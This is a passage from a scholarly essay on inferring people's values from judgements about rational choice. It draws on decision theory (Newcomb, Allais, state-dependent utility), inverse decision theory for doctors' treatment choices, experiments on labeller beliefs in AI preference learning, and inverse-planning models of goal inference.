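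A judge who seems to be criticising a desire may be criticising a belief. The same entry discusses Richard Brandt's example of a rich man who still has an aversion to luxuries that he acquired in a poor childhood. Brandt thought the man could overcome it by reminding himself that his situation had changed. Critics answer that if the man avoids luxuries only to protect his money, his mistake is in his beliefs. If he knows that he can afford anything and still dislikes luxuries, they are reluctant to call him irrational. A researcher could separate these cases by stipulating that the man knows he will never be poor again. A judge who still says that he would be irrational to turn down a good hotel is criticising the aversion itself.

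### Which outcomes count as the same

The moderate Humean accepts rules for combining preferences but none for the preferences themselves. Broome argues that this position is unstable. His example, as Mamou reports it, is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular unless staying at home is a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering. Maurice can say that it is, because staying at home then makes him look like a coward. If we count the two ways of staying at home as separate outcomes, his preferences form a consistent order, with staying at home instead of visiting Rome at the top and staying at home instead of mountaineering at the bottom.

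Anyone with circular preferences can defend them in the same way. If any difference makes two outcomes distinct, no pattern of choices is circular, and the rule against circular preferences forbids nothing. Broome sees two ways to avoid this. We could count outcomes as distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let any difference make outcomes distinct, but say that rationality requires people to be indifferent between some of them. Either way, rationality forbids some particular preferences, which a Humean cannot accept. Broome concludes that a Humean must either become an extreme Humean or give up Humeanism.

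The patient's case already requires her to be indifferent to which operation she turned down, because it assigns life with the illness a single utility. But she might say that living with the illness after refusing a 90% chance of a cure is different from living with it after refusing a 70% chance. If the judges let her value these however she likes, she can coherently accept the operation at 70% and refuse it at 90%. The researcher could then infer nothing about one version of the patient from answers about another, and bisection would be useless. This weakens the circularity objection a little, because even a researcher who cares only about coherence has to decide which differences are worth caring about.

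The philosopher James Dreier thinks Maurice's preferences are rational if he really cares about what he is turning down. Dreier would ask him to imagine choosing between mountaineering and the sort of staying at home that replaces a trip to Rome. If Maurice would rather stay at home, Dreier accepts his explanation. Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She would still rather ski than stay at home, so she fails Dreier's test, but her choices seem as sensible as Maurice's.

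Mamou holds that decision theory takes for granted a description that includes everything the agent finds relevant, and that a separate theory should settle which descriptions are legitimate. This may save the moderate Humean's position, but it is less useful to the researcher, who would already have to know a good deal about the patient's values to know what the patient finds relevant.

### Value as permissible preference

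Another response is that judgements about permissible preferences simply are judgements about value. Rabinowicz develops an account of this kind in *Values Compared* (2009), having first proposed it in *Value Relations* (2008). On his account, one thing is better than another if it ranks higher in every preference ordering that a person may rationally have. Two things are on a par if one such ordering ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher.

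If the judges accept both treatments when the operation has an 80% chance of success, the treatments are on a par, which is different from being equally good. Raising the chance to 81% improves the operation, but the judges in our example still accept both treatments. If the treatments had been equally good before, the improved operation would now be better than the medication. Rabinowicz takes this argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who compares Michelangelo with Mozart and then with a slightly better Mozart.

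His account also gives a reason not to record a separate range of admissible values for each outcome. Suppose judges accept any value from 0.60 to 0.96 for life with the illness and weekly headaches, and any value from 0.62 to 0.97 for the same life without the headaches. If any combination is allowed, a rational patient could value life with headaches at 0.90 and life without them at 0.70. The judges would presumably reject this, since every sensible patient would rather not have the headaches. Rabinowicz makes the same objection to an earlier model by Joshua Gert, which gives each item its own interval of permissible preference strengths. The researcher should instead record whole utility functions, each of which ranks life without headaches higher.

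"Both" can have a further meaning. Rabinowicz distinguishes indifference from a gap, in which someone sees reasons on each side and cannot balance them. A judge who accepts either treatment may think that rational patients can have different values of *m*, or that a rational patient need not have a definite *m* at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many decision theorists do not require people to be able to rank every pair of options, only that they could fill in the missing preferences without contradiction. A set of utility functions can represent either of the judge's possible opinions, so the researcher has to ask the judge separately which one they hold.

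Suppose two treatments are on a par and a patient prefers the medication. Critics object that if preferring it involves judging it better, her judgement is false, and it seems odd to call her preference permissible. In *Value relations revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) concedes that the model faces a number of objections and reinterprets preference to meet them. He suggests that a preference could be just a disposition to choose, or something like a perception in which one option appears better. This gives the researcher a reason to ask what the patient could choose rather than what she could think is better.

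Rabinowicz allows readers to replace "rationally required" with "there are conclusive reasons to", so his account fits a substantive reading of the judges' answers. On that reading the answers are themselves value judgements, so the researcher has not covertly added values to a neutral test. But this will not satisfy someone who hoped to derive values from a notion of rationality that did not already include them.

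### Making sense of other people

David Lewis argued that nobody can work out what a person wants without assuming that they are fairly reasonable. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asks how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man, Karl, could discover what Karl believes, desires and means. One principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, is that Karl should turn out to believe and desire roughly what he ought to. The interpreter has to use her own opinion of what Karl ought to believe and desire, allowing for what she would have believed and wanted in his place.

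In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis describes a basic desire that charity counts against. It is the desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Anyone born on a Thursday who looks after his health behaves as if he had this desire, but an interpreter should say that he simply wants a long life.

Robert Williams develops Lewis's approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). On his account, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes the best sense of how she is disposed to act, given her evidence. He argues that the standard for making sense of her has to be substantive, because coherence alone allows too many bizarre interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem illustrates this, since the interpretation on which the patient wants to die and reasons exactly backwards fits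 the behaviour as well as the ordinary one does.

If Lewis and Williams are right, the circularity objection applies to every attempt to find out what anybody wants, because everyone who interprets behaviour, including the judges, assumes that people mostly want sensible things. On this view, the method is circular, but there is no value-free alternative.

But charity does not justify everything the judges say. It applies to a person's beliefs and desires as a whole, so an interpreter can attribute an odd desire to Karl if the rest of his life makes better sense that way. Charity counts heavily against the patient who reasons backwards, but hardly at all against a patient whose *m* is 0.995. To claim that no rational patient could have such an *m*, the judges also need their own views about illness.

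The objection is therefore serious for a researcher who claims to have derived the range of *m* from rationality alone, but much less so for one who wants to know what the judges accept. The judges' answers imply a range for *m* that they have never stated and that might surprise them. Similarly, someone who compares enough of a surveyor's house prices can work out a figure for a garden, even though the surveyor may never have given one. If the judges are wrong about what is worth wanting, the range will be wrong too.

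### Stipulating some of the desires

A researcher who wants to rely less on the judges' own values can tell them more about the patient's. Suppose the patient is a violinist whose illness would stop her playing, and she cares more about playing than about anything except staying alive. Judges who would call it rational for another patient to choose the medication when the operation has an 80% chance of success might say it would not be rational for her. Every admissible *m* for the violinist would then be below 0.80. The judges would be judging her choice by her own priorities, which is closer to a test of coherence.

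But her priorities do not determine the number. She could care about playing more than about anything except staying alive, and coherently value life without it at either 0.70 or 0.90. A judge who rejects 0.90 has added a weight that the scenario left out, perhaps by thinking of what musicians are usually like. The researcher could specify the weights too, but the answers would then be less informative. If the scenario specified *m* itself, the judges would only have to compare it with *p*.

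This approach works better for separating values from things that interfere with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have preferences about their preferences, such as an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking, and that we can criticise a preference that conflicts with these. A scenario could say that the patient dreads surgery and wishes the dread didn't influence her. A judge could then object to a refusal that came from dread without having an opinion on how bad the illness is. The resulting estimate of *m* would apply only to patients who feel this way about their fear, since another patient might regard her dread of surgery as one of her reasons for refusing it.

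### The decision rule is another unknown

Judges who agree about an agent's beliefs and values can still disagree about what she should do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted she would take both.

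Some philosophers say that she should take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. They calculate that the closed box alone is worth $990,000 on average, and both boxes together $11,000. Others say that she should take both, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed and taking the open box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did. Both sides can agree that she wants money and that the predictor is reliable.

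They disagree about how to read P(*o* | *a*), the probability of an outcome if she takes an option. Those who take one box read it as the probability of the outcome given the news that she has taken the option. Those who take both read it as the probability that the option would bring the outcome about. If the researcher and the judges read it differently, the inference goes badly wrong. Suppose a judge says that she could rationally take only both boxes, and the researcher calculates in the one-boxer's way. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $1,001,000 at 1. The answer then implies that

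0.99 × *u*($1,000) + 0.01 > 0.99 × *u*($1 million),

so a million dollars can be only about 0.01 better than a thousand. The researcher would conclude that every rational agent is nearly indifferent between them. In the reverse case, with a judge who accepts only one box and a researcher who calculates in the two-boxer's way, the researcher would conclude that rational agents sometimes prefer less money.

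Most medical choices do not involve a predictor, so a careful description can usually avoid this problem. The scenario should state the chance that the operation would cure the patient, not just the recovery rate among patients who choose it, since healthier patients might be more likely to choose it.

Attitudes to risk are harder to avoid. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles. We can present each gamble as a lottery in which the agent draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random.

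| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C because the chances of winning are about the same and D's prize is much bigger. No utility function makes A strictly better than B and D strictly better than C. If winning nothing has utility 0, A is better than B only if 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is more than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), and D is better than C only if it is less than that.

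Defenders of expected utility say that tickets 12 to 100 should not matter, because within each pair they pay the same whichever gamble the agent chooses. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, at first favoured A and D, but this argument persuaded him that he had made a mistake. But Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational agent may care about the spread of a gamble's outcomes, including how bad the worst one is, as well as their average.

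One could also defend the usual choices by redescribing an outcome, as Maurice did. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million might be worse than winning nothing in a lottery that one would probably have lost. This redescription makes choosing A and D consistent with expected utility, but it again raises Broome's question of which redescriptions are allowed.

If a judge says that only A is choosable from the first pair and only D from the second, a researcher who assumes expected utility will find that the set of admissible values is empty. That at least shows that something is wrong. In the patient's case, there may be no sign of trouble. On Buchak's theory, an operation with a probability *p* of a cure is worth *r*(*p*), where the function *r* describes how much weight the agent gives to a chance of the better outcome. Expected utility is the special case in which *r*(*p*)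 = *p*. A more cautious patient might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², so that a 90% chance of a cure is worth only 0.81 to her. (With this *r*, choosing both A and D is coherent for anyone who values $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million.)

A judge might think that *m* must be exactly 0.81 but that a patient may use either rule. A patient who maximises expected utility should then have the operation if *p* is above 0.81, and a cautious patient should have it only if *p* is above 0.90. If *p* is between these values, the judge will accept either treatment. A researcher who assumes expected utility will report that reasonable people can value life with the illness anywhere from 0.81 to 0.90. But the judge thinks only 0.81 is reasonable, and the range comes entirely from allowing different attitudes to risk.

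To separate the two, the researcher could stipulate how much the patient values life with the illness and ask only about risk. The scenario might say that 100 months with the illness are as good to her as 81 months in full health. If judges let her refuse the operation only up to a 0.81 chance of success, they expect her to maximise expected utility. If they let her refuse it up to 0.90, they also allow the more cautious rule. For this to work, the researcher would also have to stipulate that each month counts equally for her.

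Alternatively, the researcher could define *m* as the chance of a cure at which the patient is indifferent between the treatments, as the standard gamble does. Then *m* would include the patient's caution and would still predict which operations she would accept. But it would not show how much of her reluctance to have surgery came from finding life with the illness tolerable, so it would be a poor guide to how much she would gain from a safe new drug that cured her.

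## What stipulating beliefs achieves and where it fails

In every example so far, the researcher has told the judges how likely the patient thinks a cure is. Economists who study real choices usually don't know how likely people think each outcome is, so they try to infer it from bets. Someone who would rather win $50 if it rains than win $50 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. This inference fails when the prize is worth more to the person in one outcome than in the other. Stipulating beliefs is one way to avoid this problem.

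### Why bets do not separate beliefs from values

In the standard example, a patient much like ours, Mrs Smith, needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to offer him bets on the outcome. Robert Aumann sketched the case in a letter to Leonard Savage, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through it in detail.

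Suppose Mr Smith is indifferent between winning $50 if the operation succeeds and winning $50 if it fails. He may think that success and failure are equally likely, and value the money equally in both cases. With probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and values of (1, 1), each bet is worth 0.5 to him. Or he may be 80% confident of success and need the money four times as much if his wife dies. With probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and values of (0.625, 2.5), each bet is again worth 0.5.

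Economists call success and failure "states", and they call utility state-dependent if the value of a prize varies with the state. We can turn any account of someone's bets into another that predicts exactly the same bets by multiplying each state's probability by a positive number and dividing the value of every prize in that state by the same number. In the example, the numbers are 1.6 and 0.4. In general, we also have to rescale the new probabilities so that they add up to 1.

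Fixing the probabilities removes this freedom. If Mr Smith's probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), his indifference implies that $50 is worth the same to him in both states. If they are (0.8, 0.2), the $50 is worth four times as much to him when the operation fails.

Baccelli describes four ways in which Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. In each case, winning $*x* is worth *x* to him if she lives.

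| Mr Smith's reaction | Value of $*x* if she dies | Chance he gives to success | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | Different beliefs at different stakes |
| He gives up worldly things | −*x* | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Nothing matters to him any more | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | Her death is impossible |
| He enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | 1/2 | Success has a chance of 2/3 |

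To see how the cautious husband's bets conflict, suppose he gives a 10% chance to his wife recovering within a week and a 50% chance to her dying. If the prize is $100, a bet on a quick recovery is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, the bets are worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, so he prefers to bet on her death.

The decision theorist would at least notice that something was wrong with the first two husbands' bets. But the last two husbands satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the theorist would tell Mrs Smith that her husband considered her death impossible, or that he put her chances at two in three, when he actually thought they were even.

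Savage's answer was to redescribe the prizes, much as Maurice redescribed staying at home. On this view, "$50 and the operation has succeeded" is a different outcome from "$50 and the operation has failed". But Savage's theory assumes that people have preferences about acts that pair any outcome with any state, so Mr Smith would need a preference about an impossible act that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that this answer rules out state-dependent utility altogether, although insurance economists routinely study people whose need for money depends on their health.

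The ambiguity is just as serious for someone trying to learn Mr Smith's values. A researcher who wrongly assumed he gave the operation an even chance would not realise how much he would need the money if his wife died.

### Adding preferences under stipulated probabilities

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement evidence about someone's actual preferences with evidence about the preferences he would have if he held certain stipulated probabilities.

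Suppose we ask Mr Smith to imagine that the operation has a 50% chance of success. He says he would then be indifferent between winning $50 if it succeeds and getting a one-in-four chance of $50 if it fails. Because success and failure are equally likely here, the money must be worth four times as much to him if the operation fails. We also know that, with his actual beliefs, he is indifferent between winning $50 if it succeeds and winning $50 if it fails. He must therefore think success is four times as likely as failure, so he gives it an 80% chance.

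This calculation uses values from the imaginary scenario to interpret his actual bets, which makes sense only if his tastes are the same in both. The consistency condition therefore requires his actual and hypothetical preferences to rank prizes the same way within each state. Suppose he actually prefers getting $50 if the operation fails to getting an even chance of $120 if it fails. He must then prefer the $50 in the imaginary scenario too. The condition does not apply to states that make no difference to his actual preferences, such as those he considers impossible.

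Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, restates the main theorem. It assumes that the prizes are lotteries and that both sets of preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. Write *q*(*s*) for the stipulated probability of state *s*, and *x*(*s*) for what a bet pays in that state. The consistency condition then holds exactly when there are probabilities *p*(*s*) and a utility function *u* for each state such that he ranks bets

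- by Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*(*s*), *s*) with his actual beliefs, and
- by Σ *q*(*s*) × *u*(*x*(*s*), *s*) with the stipulated ones.

The same utilities appear in both sums. For any two states that matter to his actual preferences, the theorem also determines how much more likely he thinks one is than the other.

Lotteries reveal how strongly he prefers one prize to another. If the prizes are sums of money, two sets of preferences can both rank more money above less and still differ about how much a second $50 adds to the first. For such prizes, Wakker therefore also requires the actual and hypothetical preferences to agree about which of two improvements matters more.

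However, Karni and Mongin argue in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) that this approach does not guarantee a unique answer, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of stipulated probabilities. Mr Smith's case shows how this can happen. The consistency condition compares prizes only within a state, so we cannot use it to tell whether he adopted the 50% chance. If he kept using his own 80%, he would also be indifferent between the plain $50 bets in the imaginary scenario, and his answers would satisfy the condition. We would wrongly conclude that the money was worth the same to him in both states, and therefore that he really gave the operation a 50% chance. If we had stipulated 80%, we would have got the right answer.

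Karni and Schmeidler's earlier approach, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), requires more hypothetical preferences. In their example, a football fan can watch a match in the stadium or at home. They assume he can rank any lottery over combinations such as "in the stadium while it rains", including lotteries with different chances of rain. With a similar consistency condition, they prove that his probabilities are unique as long as, in every state, he prefers some prize to another. Karni and Mongin confirm that this approach gives the uniqueness that the 1983 approach lacks, and *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises the result.

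According to Baccelli, this approach recovers the beliefs of three of the four husbands. For the husband to whom nothing would matter any more, it can show that he is indifferent to money if his wife dies, rather than that he thinks she can't die, but it can't show how likely he thinks her death is.

### Preferences that no choice reveals

Many economists would object that nobody can watch Mr Smith choose with beliefs he doesn't have. The 1983 theory at least uses choices he could make if his beliefs were different. Karni and Schmeidler's theory also uses his preference between "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed". He could never face this choice, because he would have to be certain both that his wife had survived and that she had died.

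Karni and Schmeidler reply that such comparisons are less strange than they seem. Before he hears the forecast, the football fan may decide to stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10%. People's choices can also change the probabilities. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land has chosen one set of chances about how long he will live over another. They admit that it is hard to imagine any experiment that would reveal people's preferences in some comparisons, but point out that Savage's theory has the same problem.

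Baccelli's stronger reply is that rejecting hypothetical preferences does not avoid the comparison. An economist who reads Mr Smith's beliefs directly from his bets has to assume that $50 is worth the same to Mr Smith whether his wife lives or dies, and no choice could reveal whether this is true. Baccelli concludes that when someone cannot influence the events in question, identifying his beliefs always requires evidence beyond his choices.

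This reply also supports asking judges about an invented patient, since all of their answers concern hypothetical choices. But we can check Mr Smith's hypothetical preferences against his real bets within each state, whereas the invented patient has made no real choices to check the judges' answers against. However, the judges only have to work out which choices would make sense for someone with the patient's beliefs, without imagining that they hold those beliefs themselves.

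### Decisions under uncertainty

A researcher who knows what probabilities a decision-maker faced can also learn about that person's values by observing their decisions. In inverse decision theory, which Davies, Swartz and colleagues developed in the mid-2000s to study doctors' treatment decisions, the researcher infers from yes-or-no decisions how bad the decision-maker considers different mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, gave the first statistical analysis of how well this works.

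One example is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *q* be the probability of a heart attack given the patient's records and test results. We can scale the losses so that treating a healthy patient has a loss of *c* and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − *c*. The expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *c* from treatment and *q* × (1 − *c*) from doing nothing. The first is no higher than the second exactly when *q* is at least *c*, so an ideal doctor treats only patients whose risk is at least *c*. The researcher can find *c* by finding the risk at which the doctor starts to treat patients, much as they can use the judges' answers to find the ends of the range for *m*.

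Laidlaw and Russell find that uncertainty makes the doctor's values easier to learn. If perfect tests showed who was having a heart attack, every doctor, whatever their *c*, would treat the sick patients and send the others home. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably estimate *c* from decisions like these, however many it uses. Doctors with different values act differently only when the tests leave some doubt.

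Patients near the threshold are the most informative. Let *d* be roughly the density of patients whose risk is close to *c*. To estimate *c* to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (*d* × ε)

decisions. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *d* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell also show that no other method could reduce these numbers by more than a constant factor.

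A researcher who can stipulate the risk does not have to wait for such patients. If the answers contained no errors, bisection could find a single threshold to within 0.05 with four questions. But Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may find hypothetical choices hard to evaluate, so their answers may be biased in ways that their real decisions are not.

Their method can also handle some doctors who reason badly. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. If the researcher knows this, the same formula applies, with the density now based on the risks that these two measurements imply. If the researcher doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The result then also requires, roughly, that a small change in *c* not make the doctor's decisions suddenly much harder to reproduce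 from other information. Laidlaw and Russell give a case in which this condition fails and nobody can recover *c*. They also show that assuming the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal is not enough, because several values of *c* could remain possible even with unlimited data. Their positive results are compatible with the theorem about planners and rewards because they restrict in advance how the doctor can go wrong.

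They also assume that the doctor minimises expected cost, and that the researcher and the doctor both know how the evidence relates to the risk. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the researcher rarely knows this in practice. The doctor's mistakes can also mislead the researcher. If a doctor's *c* is 0.30 but she thinks every patient's risk of having a heart attack is twice what it really is, she starts to treat people at a true risk of 0.15, and the researcher infers that her *c* is 0.15. The researcher would then conclude that she minds a missed heart attack almost six times as much as a needless treatment, when she really minds it a little over twice as much.

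Some later work tries to allow for mistaken beliefs. For example, a 2024 method by Marklund and Van Roy aims to separate people's goals from their beliefs about how their environment works. Stipulating the doctor's beliefs would avoid the problem if judges accepted the stipulation.

### What people assume when nobody tells them

Beliefs also matter when labellers compare the behaviour of AI agents, as with the self-driving car on the cliff road. A common model assumes that labellers judge an action by how well things would go if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose that labellers instead consider what they expect the agent to do next.

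To test this, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the traffic laws and overtook a slower car safely. Another saw the car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving.

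After removing participants who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, Dandekar and colleagues analysed 46 people in each group. They used only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive (*p* = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that a random person who had seen the crash would give more cautious answers than a random person who had seen the safe drive about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

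The effect is small, and a different rule for excluding participants might have changed it. The experiment also did not test whether people accept stipulated beliefs, because the labellers received no figure for how well the car drove. But it suggests that people supply their own belief when a question does not specify a relevant one, and that a single video can change that belief.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations to see how much such beliefs matter. They used preferences from simulated labellers to train agents to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent never moved at random, its average score was 7.92 if the labellers knew this and 1.71 if they thought it moved at random 30% of the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 if the labellers knew this and −8.45 if they expected no random moves. But when the agent moved at random 10%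 of the time, it scored higher if the labellers expected no random moves (3.11) than if they knew the true rate (1.47).

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. They note that the first remedy depends on labellers understanding the information. Judges who read about a patient's chances also have to understand them, and have to set aside their own beliefs as well.

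### How judges can depart from the scenario

Suppose a judge accepts values of *m* from 0.65 to 0.95 but believes that operations like this one succeed 80% of the time. If the researcher says that the patient expects a 99% chance of success, the judge may average the two figures and reason as if the chance were 89.5%. She will then allow the patient to refuse, and she will do so even at a stated 100%, which she treats as 90%. She treats a stated 50% as 65%, so she will allow the patient to have the operation at any stated chance of 50% or more. A researcher who assumes she used the stated chances will report a range from 0.50 to 1, which is much wider than the range she accepts because her own beliefs affected her answers.

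A judge may also think about what would be good for the patient instead of what makes sense given her beliefs. If she believes the operation has a 60% chance of success but the judge is confident the chance is 95%, he may say she could rationally have it because he thinks she would probably be fine.

Judges may also reject a probability because it seems implausible. Wakker requires the stipulated probabilities to be conceivable to the decision-maker, but judges probably need more than this. If the patient is 99% confident in a surgeon who has lost half of his patients, a judge may call her decision to have the operation irrational because her confidence is irrational. The researcher would wrongly count this as evidence about *m*. The scenario should therefore give her a good reason for her belief, such as the surgeon's results with a large number of similar patients.

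Unstated consequences cause a different kind of error. The scenario mentions a cure, death and life with the illness, but a judge may assume that the operation also involves a painful recovery. If the recovery makes a cure worth 0.97 instead of 1, an operation with a probability *p* of success is worth 0.97 × *p*. A judge whose highest admissible *m* is 0.95 will then allow the patient to refuse until *p* reaches about 0.98. The researcher will put the top of the range at 0.98 instead of 0.95 because the judge assumed a painful recovery.

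### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a comprehension check. The researcher can ask judges how likely the patient thinks a cure is, or how many of 100 such operations she would expect to succeed. This catches judges who misread the scenario but not those who understood the number and didn't believe it. Strict checks can also exclude many participants. Only 146 of Dandekar and colleagues' 259 passed, and those who pass may judge differently from those who fail.

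Researchers can also ask judges what they assumed. After participants had watched a video, Dandekar and colleagues asked them which skills the car still needed to learn. A language model then rated how positive the answers were about the car's driving, and answers from people who had seen the crash scored lower. We could similarly ask our judges, "What did you think the operation's chance of success really was?" This question should come after they have judged the patient's choice, because asking it earlier might encourage them to doubt the stated figure. The answers can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because some judges may not know what they assumed.

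Varying the stipulated probability tests whether judges use it, without relying on their reports about themselves. A judge who gives the same answer whatever the probability may be ignoring it. Stating that a cure is certain is especially useful, because refusing then makes sense only for a patient who thinks life with the illness is at least as good as full health. A judge who still says that refusing makes sense for other patients probably doesn't believe the stated probability or has assumed a consequence that wasn't stated.

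The researcher can measure this disbelief with a choice that doesn't depend on *m*. Suppose the patient thinks a new operation has a 90% chance of success and a routine one has an 85% chance, and either will kill her if it fails. Anyone who prefers a cure to death does better with the new operation. A judge who accepts the routine one is probably discounting the figure for the new one, and the researcher can lower the routine operation's chance until the judge rejects it. If the judge rejects it only below 75%, she is treating the stated 90% as about 75%.

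The researcher could also adapt Dandekar and colleagues' design. Half of the judges would first read about an operation that went well, and the other half about one that went badly. Both groups would then judge the same patient, with the same stipulated chance of success. If the groups answered differently, the stipulation would not have replaced their own beliefs.

Unstated consequences are harder to deal with. The researcher can describe the recovery, the costs and the effects on the patient's family, but no description covers everything a judge might think of. The researcher could add that the treatments are alike in every other way that matters to the patient, but judges may not believe this about an operation and a pill. Choosing treatments that really are similar may work better, for instance by replacing the pill with a procedure that requires the same hospital stay and recovery as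 the operation.

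## How people judge the rationality of others

The method needs judges who can tell which choices make sense for someone with given beliefs, and its results will be hard to use if every judge answers differently. Armstrong is hopeful about this. He thinks people overlap considerably in what they call rational and irrational. Besides anchoring, his example is drunkenness, which almost everyone thinks makes people less rational. (He adds that drink can also suppress some irrationalities, such as social phobia, and he thinks people tend to agree about that too.)

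This is an observation from ordinary life, and psychologists have tested only parts of it. In many of their experiments, people infer what someone wants from what she does, which is different from judging whether her choice is rational. Someone could be good at inferring desires without having any view about which desires a rational person may have. In either task, a group's average answer can be sensible even when its members disagree.

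### Working out goals from movements

A woman walking down a street suddenly stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that onlookers arrive at such explanations by running a model of planning backwards. Onlookers expect people to plan more or less rationally to achieve their goals, given their beliefs. They then use Bayes' rule to work out which goals would have produced the movements they saw:

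P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal).

Baker and colleagues tested this with animated agents in simple mazes. An agent can step in eight directions or stay still. Until it reaches its goal, it receives a penalty of 1 for each straight step or for staying still, and √2 for each diagonal step. The agent usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty but sometimes makes random errors.

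Suppose an agent in the middle of a long corridor wants to reach one of the two ends, and an observer thinks each is equally likely. The agent steps east. If it wanted the west end, this step would make its journey two steps longer, because it would have to come back. In the noisily rational model with a β of 1 per step, the step is about 7.4 times as likely if the agent wants the east end, so the observer should now be 88% sure that it does. A second step east raises this to 98%.

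In three experiments, participants inferred an agent's goal as it moved, inferred its goal in retrospect, and predicted what it would do next. Baker and colleagues compared versions of their inverse-planning model in which goals could change along the way or include an intermediate stop. They conclude that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in these simple displays. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse-planning models can also closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences, costs and habits.

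This ability seems to develop early. Baker and colleagues cite studies of infants between six and twelve months old who watched shapes move around obstacles. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, the infants could infer the third. A judge does something similar when she reads about the patient and works out which treatment would suit someone with a particular *m*.

But the maze experiments differ from the method in two ways. In the model, the agent can see the whole maze, so its beliefs are always true, whereas the method lets a researcher stipulate beliefs that the judge thinks are false. The participants also inferred the agent's goals by assuming it was roughly rational, so they did not have to decide whether it was.

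A judge who says that the patient could not rationally refuse must also think that no rational patient has values that would make refusing sensible. The closest thing to this belief in Baker and colleagues' formula is P(goal), which is how likely the observer thinks each goal is. But a goal's likelihood is different from its rationality. Few people want to own every postmark from Belgium, but few would call that goal irrational. Many people want a cigarette even though they think it would be irrational to smoke it.

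### Working out preferences from choices

Alice orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes eggplant. But if hers was also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the sandwich to get the cookie. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) proposes that people make these inferences by inverting a model of choice. The observer assumes that an option's value is the sum of the values of its parts and that people are noisily rational when they choose, and uses Bayes' rule to infer how much the chooser values each part.

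In their simplified example, each kind of candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the person choosing. Before seeing her choice, the observer thinks there is a 0.40 chance that candy X is worth 2 to her. Different choices change this as follows:

| Bag she chose | Bags she turned down | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 0.40 |
| A and X | B | 0.45 |
| X | A | 0.51 |
| X | A, and another with B | 0.56 |

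The first choice provides no information about X because both bags contain it. The last provides the most because she passed up two alternatives to get X and nothing else.

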